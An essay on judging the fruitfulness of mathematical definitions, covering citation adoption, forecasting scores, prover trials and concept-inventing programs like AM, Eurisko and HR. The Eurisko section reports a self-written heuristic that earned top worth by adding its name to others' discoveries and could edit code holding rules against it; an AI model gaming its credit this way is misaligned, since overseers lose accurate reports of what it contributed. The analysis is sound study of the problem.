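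However, people can use an idea widely while rarely citing the paper that introduced it. Pearson's paper contains the method now called *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Harold Hotelling developed the method independently in 1933 and named it, and statisticians used it for decades before 2002. The date in the table shows only when people began to cite Pearson heavily.

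The experts nearest to an author may also have been right to ignore a paper. For about 80% of the thousand papers with the highest beauty coefficients, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Perhaps the idea was of little use in its own field but very useful in another, where researchers had not yet asked the relevant question. Engineers and scientists can also differ over how useful a paper is. For some 850,000 papers, *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated one beauty coefficient from citations in patents and another from citations in papers, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between them. Each community thus judges a definition for its own purposes, as one would expect from Pinder's account of fruitfulness.

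Researchers have drawn different conclusions about how common long delays are. Ke and colleagues found no gap in values of B between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Wolfgang Glänzel and Garfield, whose work Mir and Ausloos summarize, examined about half a million papers from 1980 and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. The findings are compatible, because the vast majority of papers in Ke and colleagues' data have a low B. But neither study can detect a useful idea that nobody has noticed yet, since both use citations to find the important papers.

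A long period with few citations is still evidence against a paper. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, recalls his earlier finding that the probability of a barely cited paper becoming widely cited falls rapidly the longer it has been neglected. So we can grow more confident over time that a neglected definition is not useful, though Pearson's century-long wait is a reason not to be certain.

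Garfield introduced the term "delayed recognition" in 1980, in the article that Mir and Ausloos looked up. By the end of 2004, other authors had cited the article only ten times. That year Garfield and Glänzel published an article dismissing delayed recognition as a myth, and van Raan published his paper on Sleeping Beauties, which did not cite Garfield's article. Research on the subject then grew quickly.

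Mir and Ausloos conclude that Garfield's article is a Sleeping Beauty. It is a borderline case, since it received twenty citations in the four years after waking, an average of exactly five a year, and van Raan's later criterion requires more than five. The idea spread under a new name with hardly any change in content. The name may have helped, but van Raan also offered new measurements, so one can't credit the name alone.

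### Whose ideas people take up

The argument from adoption also assumes that little besides usefulness affects what experts adopt. In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) tested whether an idea's adoption depends on who proposes it, using about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. A program picked out the distinctive scientific terms in each thesis and recorded the pairs that no earlier thesis had combined. One student, for example, was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys". The researchers then measured how often later theses used each new pair.

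The average thesis introduced nine new pairs, and later authors never took up about half of all new pairs. Women and nonwhite students introduced more new pairs than men and white students did, but later authors used their pairs less often. Part of the gap between women and men may arise because women made slightly more links between distant subjects, such as "genetic algorithm" and "HIV-1". Later authors were less likely to take up these links than links between closely related subjects, such as "fracture behavior" and "ceramic composition".

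Hofstra and colleagues compared students from the same institution, discipline and year. They could not measure how useful each pair of words was, so they can't rule out that some of the less popular pairs deserved less attention. With a sample of about 345,000 theses, even a very small difference in uptake can be statistically significant. A pair of words is also only a rough stand-in for a concept. For example, they also count the first combination of "masculinity" with "justify" in a thesis as an innovation.

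A newer study partly supports this picture. In *The Innovation Recognition Paradox*, Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues (2026) studied 261,452 papers by single authors in the United States. They estimated how surprising each paper's combinations of concepts and of cited journals were, given recent trends. Women's papers combined journals in more surprising ways, and men's papers did so with concepts. The second result conflicts with the claim that women introduce more new links between concepts, although the difference is small, about a fifth as large as the difference for journals.

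Biliotti and colleagues also distinguish the spread of an idea from the credit for it. They call a paper *prescient* if its combination of sources was surprising when it appeared and became ordinary later. Women's papers were more prescient than men's. Yet among equally innovative papers, women's appeared in less prestigious journals and tended to earn less citation credit. Citation counts would therefore miss some ideas that caught on. Prescience is also an imperfect measure, because a paper may have anticipated a trend without causing it.

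Both studies were observational and inferred gender from names. Ideally, a test of how much adoption depends on social influence would let the same ideas spread several times independently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran an experiment of this kind with pop songs.

### Eight parallel histories

Early popularity can attract more users, a process known as *cumulative advantage*. Suppose two definitions are equally good and each has one user. Every new author picks one of them with a probability equal to its share of the existing users. The first new author is equally likely to choose either, but if she chooses A, the next chooses A with probability 2/3. Once there are 100 users, A is equally likely to have any number of them from 1 to 99. About half the time, one definition ends up with at least three times as many users as the other purely by chance.

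Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how other people's choices affected 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and the bands. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The download counts in each world started from zero.

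All eight worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, but a song's success varied more between worlds than between groups who chose independently. Success was also more unequal in every world than in the independent group. Both effects grew stronger when the researchers ran the experiment again with the songs listed in order of popularity.

Quality, measured by a song's popularity among people who chose independently, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If concepts behave like songs, adoption can help weed out very bad definitions but is a poor way to rank the decent ones.

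Concepts may spread differently from songs. Downloading a song takes a moment, and the listener loses little if she has chosen badly. A clumsy definition makes every proof that uses it harder, which gives a mathematician who has adopted one a reason to look for a better one. But the more proofs she has written with it, the more work it is to switch. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real cultural markets than in their experiment, but we can't infer from their results whether, in science, the incentive to find a better definition outweighs the work of switching.

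### Inflated counts

Once employers and funders reward citations, authors have reasons to collect them that are unrelated to the value of an idea. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, looked for signs of this in data on more than 120 million papers. The share of papers that cite earlier work by one of their authors rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014. The largest number of such self-citations in a single paper rose from 10 in 1950 to over 250 in 2013. Researchers who started in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, compared with 4.05 for those who started in 2000.

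Much of the change that Fire and Guestrin attribute to Goodhart's law has more innocent explanations. They count a citation as a self-citation if the two papers share any author, so self-citations become more frequent as author lists and reference lists grow longer, even if nobody's motives change. Surveys are better evidence about motives. Fire and Guestrin cite one by Eric Fong and Allen Wilhite, who collected over 12,000 responses from scholars in eighteen disciplines. Most respondents disapproved of manipulating metrics, but many felt pressure to do it.

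Citation counts can mislead even when nobody intends to cheat. An earlier analysis found that citations of Garfield's 1980 article surged in the years up to 1985. Mir and Ausloos traced the whole surge to six citations by Garfield himself. He was writing regularly about the subject in a magazine he owned and edited, and had good reason to cite his earlier article. But anyone who took the surge as evidence of adoption would have thought the concept was spreading when almost nobody else was using it.

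Excluding self-citations corrects that mistake, but it does not stop a *citation ring*, a group whose members agree to cite one another. Suppose five people have each proposed a definition, and each writes four papers a year that cite the other four definitions. Every definition then collects 16 citations a year, none of them a self-citation. That is more than most papers receive in five years. Fire and Guestrin report that 72.1% of the papers published in 2009 still had no citations after that long. Someone with a program that writes passable papers could inflate the counts alone. A model trained to predict citations would learn from the inflated counts as well as the genuine ones.

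### What adoption can still tell us

A defender of adoption as a measure can grant all this and still argue that the counts contain information nobody can get by reading a new definition. Each user has tried the definition on some problem, and many would have dropped it if it had failed. Luck and fashion may distort the record of any one concept, but the distortions should partly cancel out over many concepts and years.

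The direct evidence for this is mixed. *Negotiating knowledge*, a study of scientists' networks, defends citation counts by pointing to their correlation with awards, prizes and promotions. But the people who decide on promotions often look at citation counts, so this correlation is partly circular. In the *Patterns* editorial *How we measure our impact*, Hufton (2025) notes that studies comparing citations with independent measures of quality have reached conflicting conclusions.

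Averaging reduces the effect of luck. Suppose luck typically shifts the number of times people use a definition by about 30, up or down, and that without luck, definitions made by one method would get 10 more uses than those made by another. If we compare one definition from each method, the typical error in the difference is 30 × √2, or about 42, which is too large for us to detect the advantage of 10. If we compare the averages of 100 definitions from each, the error shrinks to about 4.2, and the advantage will usually show. This calculation assumes that luck affects each definition independently, which is doubtful when definitions compete for the same users.

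Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects a whole group. If the first method belongs to a famous laboratory and fame adds 10 uses to each of its definitions, the average will be 10 too high whether it covers 100 definitions or a million. One can try to correct for fame and the size of the field, but only as far as one can measure them.

Adoption is the strongest evidence that a definition is fruitful when several communities have used the definition for different purposes over a long time. A fashion in one field, or respect for one author, is less likely to explain adoption by chemists, economists and engineers. Lack of adoption is weaker evidence that a definition is unfruitful, especially in the first few years. Like any measure that depends on past use, adoption is most informative about old concepts, for which people least need a forecast.

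### How to test the argument

An experiment could combine the parallel worlds of Salganik and colleagues with a measure of advance. Researchers would give several hundred mathematics students two rival definitions of the same notion, along with problems that take a few hours to solve. In a control group, they would assign the definitions at random and count the problems each student solved, to measure how much each definition helps regardless of its popularity.

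In eight separate groups, students would instead choose a definition after seeing how many earlier participants in their group had chosen each. The researchers would attach a famous name to one of the definitions at random. If the argument from adoption is right, students in nearly every group should more often choose the definition that helped more in the control group, whether or not it has the famous name. Repeating the experiment with definitions that are closer in usefulness would show how much more useful a definition has to be to reliably overcome an early lead that its rival gained by chance.

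A few hours can't show what happens over decades, so we would also want historical evidence. Historians could collect 100 pairs of rival definitions for which there is now an independent measure of success, such as how accurately each predicts new data. For each pair, they would check which definition was more widely used ten years after both had appeared, counting mentions in the full text of papers as well as citations. If adoption were unrelated to success, the more widely used definition would also be the more successful one in about 50 pairs, give or take 5. A count of 65 would be good evidence that adoption tells us something about success.

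The defender also claims that we learn more from a definition's adoption than from its wording. To check this, the historians would show the same pairs to readers, without any record of how the definitions were used, and ask which definition looks more promising. The readers would need enough training to understand the definitions but should come from other fields, because specialists would recognize the winners.

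## Scoring a definition before anyone has used it

Adoption can take decades to reveal what a definition is worth, but someone who has to choose among fifty new definitions needs an answer the same day. There is a simple argument that nobody can supply one:

1. A definition's fruitfulness lies in what people later do with it.
2. What they can do with it depends on facts that its wording doesn't show.
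3. Whoever scores a definition at proposal has only its wording and what they already know.
4. So a score at proposal can't measure fruitfulness. At best it forecasts it.

The conclusion is right, but it rules out less than it seems to. Insurers profit from forecasts only somewhat better than chance. A judge's existing knowledge can also help a lot. Euler's criterion, for example, would have given a mathematician in 1798 good reason to expect the Legendre symbol to be fruitful.

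The third step also assumes that the judge doesn't try the definition out. A program can spend an afternoon proving things with a new definition, but then the definition has had a little use. Trials take time and money, so the first question is how well people and programs can forecast without them.

### What an AUROC measures

Researchers often grade a score of this kind by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Suppose that two of five definitions turn out to be fruitful, and a score gives these two 8 and 4 and the others 6, 3 and 1. The fruitful definition has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a fruitful and an unfruitful definition, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

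A tie counts as half a success. A score that gives every definition the same number therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, which is also what random guessing gets on average. Only the order of the scores affects the AUROC, so changing the 8 to 800 would make no difference.

### Main definitions in Mathlib

Gangloff studied which theorems mathematicians single out, and then ran the same analysis on definitions. Many files in Mathlib open with documentation that lists the file's main definitions. Of the 43,306 definitions that people wrote for the library, 2,735 appear on such a list. Gangloff tried to pick these out in three ways:

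- *Form* covers what one can compute as soon as the definition is written. It includes the definition's length, the number and kind of its arguments, how much the text surprises a language model, how closely it resembles earlier items, and how long a chain of earlier items it rests on.
- *Usage* covers what happened afterwards, such as how many later items use the definition, how many subfields they belong to, and its PageRank.
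- *A language-model judge* is a language model asked to rate an item's value. Gangloff's main judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, released in 2024, which gave each item a digit from 0 to 9 without seeing its name.

Gangloff fitted a weight to each form and usage feature on part of the library and tested the result on other files. The AUROC compares items only within the same subfield. The table also gives results for theorems that the documentation lists as main results.

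| Score | Definitions | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 0.609 | 0.783 |
| Usage | 0.677 | 0.581 |
| Form and usage together | 0.682 | 0.783 |
| Language-model judge | 0.549 | 0.759 |

Usage is the best of the three predictors for definitions, and combining it with form improves the prediction only a little. For theorems, form predicts well, and adding usage doesn't improve the prediction.

Suppose the scores of main definitions and other definitions follow two bell curves of equal width, and an editor keeps the top-scoring tenth. If she chose at random instead, she would keep 10% of the main definitions. She would keep about 13% with the judge's scores (0.549), about 18% with form and about 25% with usage. With a score as good as the one for theorems (0.783), she would keep about 38%. Form therefore carries some information about a new definition, but an editor who relied on it would discard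 about four out of five main definitions.

The difference between theorems and definitions makes sense because only theorems have proofs. Gangloff found that the theorems people single out tend to have proofs that are long for their statements and rest on a deep chain of earlier results. For definitions, Gangloff had to use the defining expression in place of a proof. The weights learned on theorems did barely better than chance on definitions, with an AUROC of 0.522. Gangloff concludes that people value definitions for what they make possible, whereas they value theorems for their content.

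In a second test, Gangloff took 7,577 definitions that were in Mathlib on 1 July 2024 and tried to predict which would be in the most-used tenth in the 2026 version. When the model already included how much each definition was used in July 2024, adding features of form did not improve the predictions (the AUROC changed by −0.002). In predicting which definitions would gain the most use, these features raised the AUROC by at most 0.013, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

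Gangloff infers that a definition's form doesn't predict its use, but the test supports a narrower claim. Most of these definitions presumably already had a record of use, and form may have added nothing because that record reflected whatever form could reveal. A newly proposed definition has no such record, so a better test would score each definition on the day it entered Mathlib and compare that score with its use two years later.

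### How far to trust these figures

The study is a preprint by a single author, and its labels are a rough proxy for fruitfulness. Contributors list a definition as "main" to help readers navigate a file, so the label separates it from nearby helper definitions rather than from alternatives that Mathlib might have adopted. They may also list a definition because they plan to build on it, so some of the link between usage and the label may reflect their plans rather than the definition's merits.

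Other features of the data may make forecasting look harder than it is. Haphazard labelling lowers every score's AUROC, which may be one reason why even usage reaches only 0.677. All 43,306 definitions had also already passed Mathlib's review. A machine's raw output would contain many worse ones, and a score that is weak on this data might still be good at removing them.

The judge's poor performance is the least secure finding. The model was two years old by the time of the study, and Gangloff asked it to rate a "result" on a scale from "a routine technical lemma" to "a famous landmark theorem", where a definition has no obvious place. A stronger model with a better prompt might do much better. On theorems, though, the judge beat the features only on curated lists, which Gangloff attributes to what the model had learned about the *canon*, the results that people teach, survey and list as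 landmarks. That may not help it score a new definition, which isn't in the canon yet.

The figure for usage is compatible with the finding by Li and colleagues that centrality in Mathlib reflects infrastructure, because the two studies looked at different things. Infrastructure stood out at the very top of Li and colleagues' rankings, whereas an AUROC depends on all the pairs. A ranking can have infrastructure in its first fifty places and still put main definitions above helper definitions in two thirds of pairs. Gangloff also left out the directories that contain mostly machinery and many of the items that Lean generates. In addition, good definitions often become infrastructure, as the real numbers have.

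Hindsight in the data could distort a repeat of the study, even with better judges. Gangloff had a language model write close variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and tested whether the features could be used to identify the real one. Ranking by the features put the real theorem first in 62% of groups, against 26% for guessing. But nearly all of this success came from features that measured how well a statement fitted the preceding text in its file, which authors write to lead up to the theorem they have already chosen. Without those features, the real theorem came first in 33% of groups, against 21% for guessing (these groups were larger because they included trivial variants). The same problem would affect a test of rival definitions, since whoever wrote the rest of the file already knew which definition had been adopted.

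### Ratings before and after the work

Judges have been tested more on research ideas, which pose a similar problem because an idea may read well and still lead nowhere. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much ratings of ideas change once someone has carried them out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language processing to carry out. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and were not allowed to change the core method.

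Experts had rated the ideas on ten-point scales beforehand. Afterwards, 58 expert reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
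| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ones on all four scales before the work and lower on all four afterwards, although the final differences are too small to be statistically significant with 43 ideas. Ratings fell significantly further for the AI's ideas than for the human ones on every scale. Most correlations between the ratings of individual ideas before and after were weak, and the correlation for excitement was negative for the AI's ideas.

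The correlations are probably weak partly because of noise, since a handful of reviewers can't rate a project very precisely. Noise doesn't explain why the ratings of the AI's ideas fell so much further. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished projects considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that earlier raters had missed. Those earlier raters were human experts, so the problem isn't confined to language-model judges.

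A definition leaves less room for persuasive writing than a research proposal does, so the fall might be smaller for definitions. But an AI system can write a paragraph motivating each definition, and the experiment is a reason to hide that paragraph from the judge.

### Stronger judges

The judges of 2026 are much stronger models than the ones Gangloff used. No study has tested them on new definitions as directly as Gangloff did, but several have tested them on research ideas, with modest results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the estimated figure for human researchers is 77%. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard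 errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The pairs should also have been fairly clear, because Baig and colleagues had the researchers talk through their disagreements and kept only labels given with strong confidence.

A prediction can match researchers' judgment and still be wrong about the outcome. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested whether models could pick which of two published methods had performed better on a public leaderboard. GPT-5 picked the winner in 61.1% of pairs. A much smaller model reached 77.1% after training on about 10,600 pairs with known winners.

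This is the most encouraging result for scoring definitions at proposal, because it suggests that a judge can learn from outcomes what it doesn't pick up from general reading. However, Mule and colleagues deliberately spread the training and test ideas over the same years, so in the main test the model could learn what was working at the time, though they report that its skill carried over to later papers from other fields. Training a judge of definitions the same way would require thousands of pairs of rival definitions with known winners. Definitions have no leaderboards to supply them, and historians would struggle to assemble even a hundred.

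Judges may also be biased against unusual ideas, or mistaken about which ones are promising. *HindSight* (2026) compared a model's ratings of AI-generated ideas with how well the ideas matched papers that researchers later wrote. Ideas that the model rated as more novel or expected to have more impact matched later work less often (correlations of −0.29 and −0.22), while ideas that it rated as more feasible matched more often (0.25). The method explains part of this, since few other people are about to write up a truly original idea.

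The newest models are no better than older ones at judging which of their own ideas are worth pursuing. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave seven recent papers to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, estimated how likely each was to pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models audited the results.

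In 38% of cases, a model's top choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. The top choice did better by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

The models were better at predicting results. Kanke measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, while predicting the overall pass rate every time scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, which had read only the paper and the short descriptions of the experiments, predicted about as well as the copy that had designed them.

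When Kanke used the models as judges, their first choices were less likely than random picks to be experiments that went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of. This is a bad sign for using models to judge definitions, because forecasts are most needed for definitions that aren't obvious. The test has no human baseline, though. Models supplied all the labels, so the 38% agreement may partly reflect preferences that the models share.

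Asking several models and taking a vote helps less than one would hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that leading models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.42 between their errors on a standard test. On that test, six such models were equivalent to only about 1.9 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models, which made different mistakes, raised the figure to 3.8.

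Models also tend to approve too many ideas. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,099 machine-learning proposals with reviewers' scores for soundness, and Kanke summarizes its finding as a strong bias toward approval. A model that approves nearly everything may still rank ideas sensibly, but it doesn't help anyone decide how many to keep.

### Trying the definition out

If forecasts are this weak, the obvious alternative is to try out a new definition straight away. A researcher could give an automated prover the same problems and the same computing time under three conditions, or *arms*, with no new definition in the first, the proposed one in the second, and a rival in the third. An explicit definition can always be eliminated from a proof, so the arms can differ only in what the prover finds in the time allowed, which is what a definition is supposed to improve.

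Someone other than the proposer should choose the problems, preferably before seeing the definition, and state them in the old vocabulary. Otherwise the trial may consist of questions that are natural to ask only with the new definition. The problems should also be *held out*, meaning the system never worked on them while devising the definition.

LEGO-Prover, a system that builds a library of lemmas as it proves theorems, seemed to benefit from its library. But *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found evidence only that the system used lemmas, not that it reused them from one problem to the next. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) measured the quality of a system's lemmas by counting the successful proofs that used them. Of 78 proofs that no competing system had found, 69 needed at least one of the lemmas. This is good evidence that the lemmas helped with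 the programs they were written for, but it doesn't show that they would help with others.

*DreamProver* (2026) tested lemma libraries on new problems. The system solved 104 of 154 inequality problems with a library it had repeatedly revised, 76 with a library built in a single pass, and 53 with one that had grown too large. The same prover solved more than 53 with no library. Unlike a count of uses, a trial can therefore show that an addition does harm.

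There is also a precedent in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures* (2026), which gave several provers the same 1,374 problems with and without added lemmas. In a related set of a hundred runs, one prover used lemmas extracted from proofs of easy theorems to try to prove harder ones. Together the runs proved 143 theorems beyond the 554 in the baseline, but the median run added only about 32. Quoting the total as the benefit of a single set of lemmas would overstate that benefit several times over.

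Definitions need more preparation than lemmas do, because mathematicians usually prove a few dozen basic facts about a definition and then work from those facts. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of a large proof that an AI agent wrote in Lean, found that the agent's proofs about its own definitions were very bad at first and noticeably better once it had proved such facts. A trial that skips this step could therefore reject a good definition because it lacks facts that would take an afternoon to prove. Each arm of the trial should get the same amount of time to prepare, including the arm without a new definition, which can use that time to prove more facts about the old concepts.

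### How many problems a trial needs

Suppose that a prover attempts 200 problems in each arm and solves 80 without the new definition and 96 with it. The success rate rises from 40% to 48%, which looks like a clear improvement. If the results in the two arms are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.48 × 0.52/200) ≈ 0.049.

The gain of 0.08 is only about 1.6 standard errors, so a useless definition could fairly easily have produced it by luck.

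Rival definitions will often be closer than this. To separate 48% from 45% at two standard errors, each arm needs

4 × (0.48 × 0.52 + 0.45 × 0.55)/0.03² ≈ 2,200 problems.

Even then, if the true difference were three points, the measured difference would reach two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to four times out of five would take about 4,500 problems per arm.

Using the same problems in both arms usually reduces these numbers, because problems that are easy or impossible either way no longer add noise. Suppose that, of the 200 problems, the prover solves 70 in both arms, 26 only with the definition and 10 only without it. The totals are still 96 and 80, but only the 36 problems with different results affect the comparison. If the definition made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favor either arm, and the gap of 16 would have a standard error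 of √36 = 6, so the gain is 2.7 standard errors. If the prover's results were more erratic, with 46 problems solved only with the definition and 30 only without it, the same gain would be 1.8 standard errors. A researcher should therefore report the result for each problem, not just the totals.

A machine can practically work through a few thousand problems, at least in fields with plenty of material. But these are old problems, so such a trial favours definitions that help with existing work over concepts like Riemann's, which were valuable for the new questions they raised.

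Gangloff suggests a looser trial, in which a system keeps a new definition provisionally, uses it to state and prove new results, and then judges it by that use. A concept like Riemann's could pass this trial. But someone must decide which of the new results are worth having, and a system that chooses its own problems can choose ones that make its definition look good.

### Help for machines and help for people

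A definition may help a prover without helping anyone else. The reviewers in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* found files with a dozen very specific definitions that were useful in just one proof. The definitions worked by the agent's own standard, because it had completed the proof with them. The reviewers thought superfluous definitions could harm later development by putting a barrier between users and the function they need to work with.

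The people who maintain Mathlib also require more than correctness. A lemma has to be new to the library, suitably general and easy to find, and the proof checker doesn't test for any of these. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a system that produced 1,506 machine-checked lemmas. Its developers chose six, tidied the names and proofs by hand and submitted them to Mathlib. By the time of the paper, the maintainers had accepted three and rejected one as redundant, and the developers had not pursued the other two.

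Machines and people probably benefit from different definitions. A prover can keep track of thirty nested clauses that a human reader couldn't follow, so it gains less from a definition that only makes a statement easier to read. It gains more from one that resembles its training data, which could put a better but unfamiliar concept at a disadvantage. People often want a definition that suggests a picture, and a success rate on proofs may not reflect that at all.

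The chess experiment with AlphaZero is some evidence that people can learn the same concepts as machines, since grandmasters improved on most of the concepts they studied, all of which machine students had already learned. But Schut and colleagues did not teach the grandmasters any concepts that the machine students had failed to learn, so we can't tell whether the machines' results predicted the grandmasters' results.

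A direct test would try twenty pairs of rival definitions on both provers and mathematics students, using the same problems where possible. If helping provers were unrelated to helping people, both groups would favour the same definition in about ten pairs, and they would agree on fifteen or more only about 2% of the time. The answer matters little to a company that only wants a program to verify its software, because help to the prover is enough. If the goal is for mathematicians to understand something they didn't understand before, a trial on provers is one more proxy.

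## Programs rewarded for inventing concepts

Programs that invent mathematical concepts have existed since the 1970s. Even a few definitions can be combined in more ways than any computer could examine, so these programs need a score to decide which concepts to build on. Bundy, Colton and Walsh (2000), in *On the Notion of Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Discovery*, regard deciding what is interesting as central to this work. The program uses the score both to rate the concept it has just proposed and to determine what it proposes next, so an error in the score can grow.

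### AM and the prime numbers

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, the "Automated Mathematician", for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. It started with elementary ideas about sets and lists, but no concept of number. It made new concepts by altering, combining and restricting the ones it had, guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of heuristics as 243, all written by hand.

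Every concept in AM had a numerical rating of its worth. According to Gangloff, the heuristics rated a concept by factors such as how many examples it had and whether it was linked to highly rated concepts, and AM used the ratings to choose what to explore next.

AM found the primes by looking at extreme cases. Once it had multiplication, it could list the divisors of a number, and one of its heuristics was to examine numbers with unusually few. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), and those with exactly three are the squares of the primes (4, 9, 25, 49 and so on). An unexpected connection like this one raised the worth of the concepts involved, so AM continued to study primes.

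AM's later concepts were much duller. Lenat concluded that this was because its heuristics, which he had written with sets in mind, gave poor guidance about numbers.

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned whether the heuristics explained even the early successes. They argued that Lenat's published description did not match the program. He had described a simple, uniform procedure, but some important steps seemed to depend on special-purpose code that he had not fully explained. Readers therefore couldn't tell which discoveries came from general rules and which from code that made them likely.

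Lenat and John Seely Brown offered a different explanation in the same year. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and they argued that small changes to such programs often produce meaningful mathematics. For example, we can define two lists as equal if both are empty, or if their first entries are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. If we delete the condition about first entries, the definition says only that the two lists have the same length, which is the idea behind counting.

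If they were right, Lisp accounts for much of what AM discovered. One could have tested this by running AM with its worth scores replaced by random numbers. If the random version had also found the primes, AM's discovery of them would not have been evidence that the scores worked.

### Eurisko's undeserving heuristic

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated its heuristics as concepts, like the ones it studied. As Gangloff explains, a heuristic could therefore create, change and rate other heuristics, for instance by making a narrower version of one that had often led to interesting concepts. This was a natural response to AM's decline, because the program could now develop rules for each new subject it entered.

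Heuristics also had a worth, which went up when they contributed to a valuable discovery. In the early 1980s Lenat reported that one of the heuristics Eurisko had written for itself soon reached almost the highest worth possible. He couldn't tell why until he watched it run and saw that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery.

Suppose ten heuristics each make one discovery, and an eleventh makes none but adds its name to the record of each. The first ten each get credit for one discovery, while the eleventh gets credit for ten and so has the highest worth in the system.

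A rule against such behaviour would not have been enough, because Eurisko's heuristics could modify the code that contained the rule. Lenat ended up protecting a small part of the program from the heuristics.

The discoveries may have been good, and Eurisko may have rated them correctly. The mistake was to treat a record of credit as a measure of what each heuristic had contributed. Nobody could have detected the mistake from the worth scores, since an excellent heuristic would have had the same score. Lenat found it by examining what the heuristic did.

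### HR and the refactorable numbers

HR, which Simon Colton developed with Bundy and Walsh in the late 1990s, builds concepts with a small set of *production rules*. Each rule makes a new definition from one or two old ones, for instance by counting the objects that satisfy a condition. Gangloff lists novelty, surprisingness, applicability and comprehensibility among the measures by which HR scored concepts. Tsoukalas and colleagues rebuilt several of HR's measures for their own experiments. Their versions include:

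- *applicability*, the share of the cases examined so far that are examples of the concept;
- *comprehensibility*, 1 divided by the number of steps it took to construct the concept;
- *productivity*, the share of the concepts and statements in the theory that the program built using this concept;
- *novelty*, which depends on how many other entries in the theory have the same examples.

Applicability is easy to compute by hand. The table compares three concepts on the numbers from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 100. A number is *refactorable* if the number of its divisors is one of its divisors. For example, 12 is refactorable because it has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), and 6 is one of them.

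| Concept | Applicability, 1 to 10 | Applicability, 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Refactorable | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Greater than 3 and less than 10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The dull concept ranks first on the short range and last on the long one, so the ranking depends on how many cases the program has checked. On either range, "equal to itself" beats all three with a perfect score of 1.

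Comprehensibility is harder to exploit in this way, but it favours concepts that take few steps to build from the starting point. "Even" scores 1/2 because it can be built from multiplication in two steps, by defining "divides" and then fixing the divisor at 2. "Prime" scores 1/3 because it takes three steps: defining "divides", counting the divisors and requiring the count to be 2.

Productivity comes closest to a count of downstream use, but the program that computes the score also uses the concepts. If it is set to build on productive concepts first, a concept with an early lead will keep gaining, as songs did in the experiment by Salganik and colleagues.

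HR's best-known invention is the refactorable number, a number that is divisible by how many divisors it has. At least one pleasant theorem follows from this definition, that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. If n is odd and refactorable, its number of divisors is itself a divisor of n, and so must be odd. Divisors come in pairs, d and n/d, so there can be an odd number of them only if some d is paired with itself, which makes n equal to d². For example, 9 has three divisors and 225 has nine.

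Colton later learned that Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had studied the same numbers in 1990 under the name "tau numbers". The concept was new to HR, but a novelty measure that compares a concept only with the program's own theory can't show whether someone else has already thought of it.

The coincidence is mildly encouraging, because professional mathematicians had independently found the concept worth a paper. But it is weak evidence of fruitfulness, because the definition is short and combines two of the most familiar ideas in number theory, so several people might come across it whether or not it is fruitful.

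### FERMAT's list of known concepts

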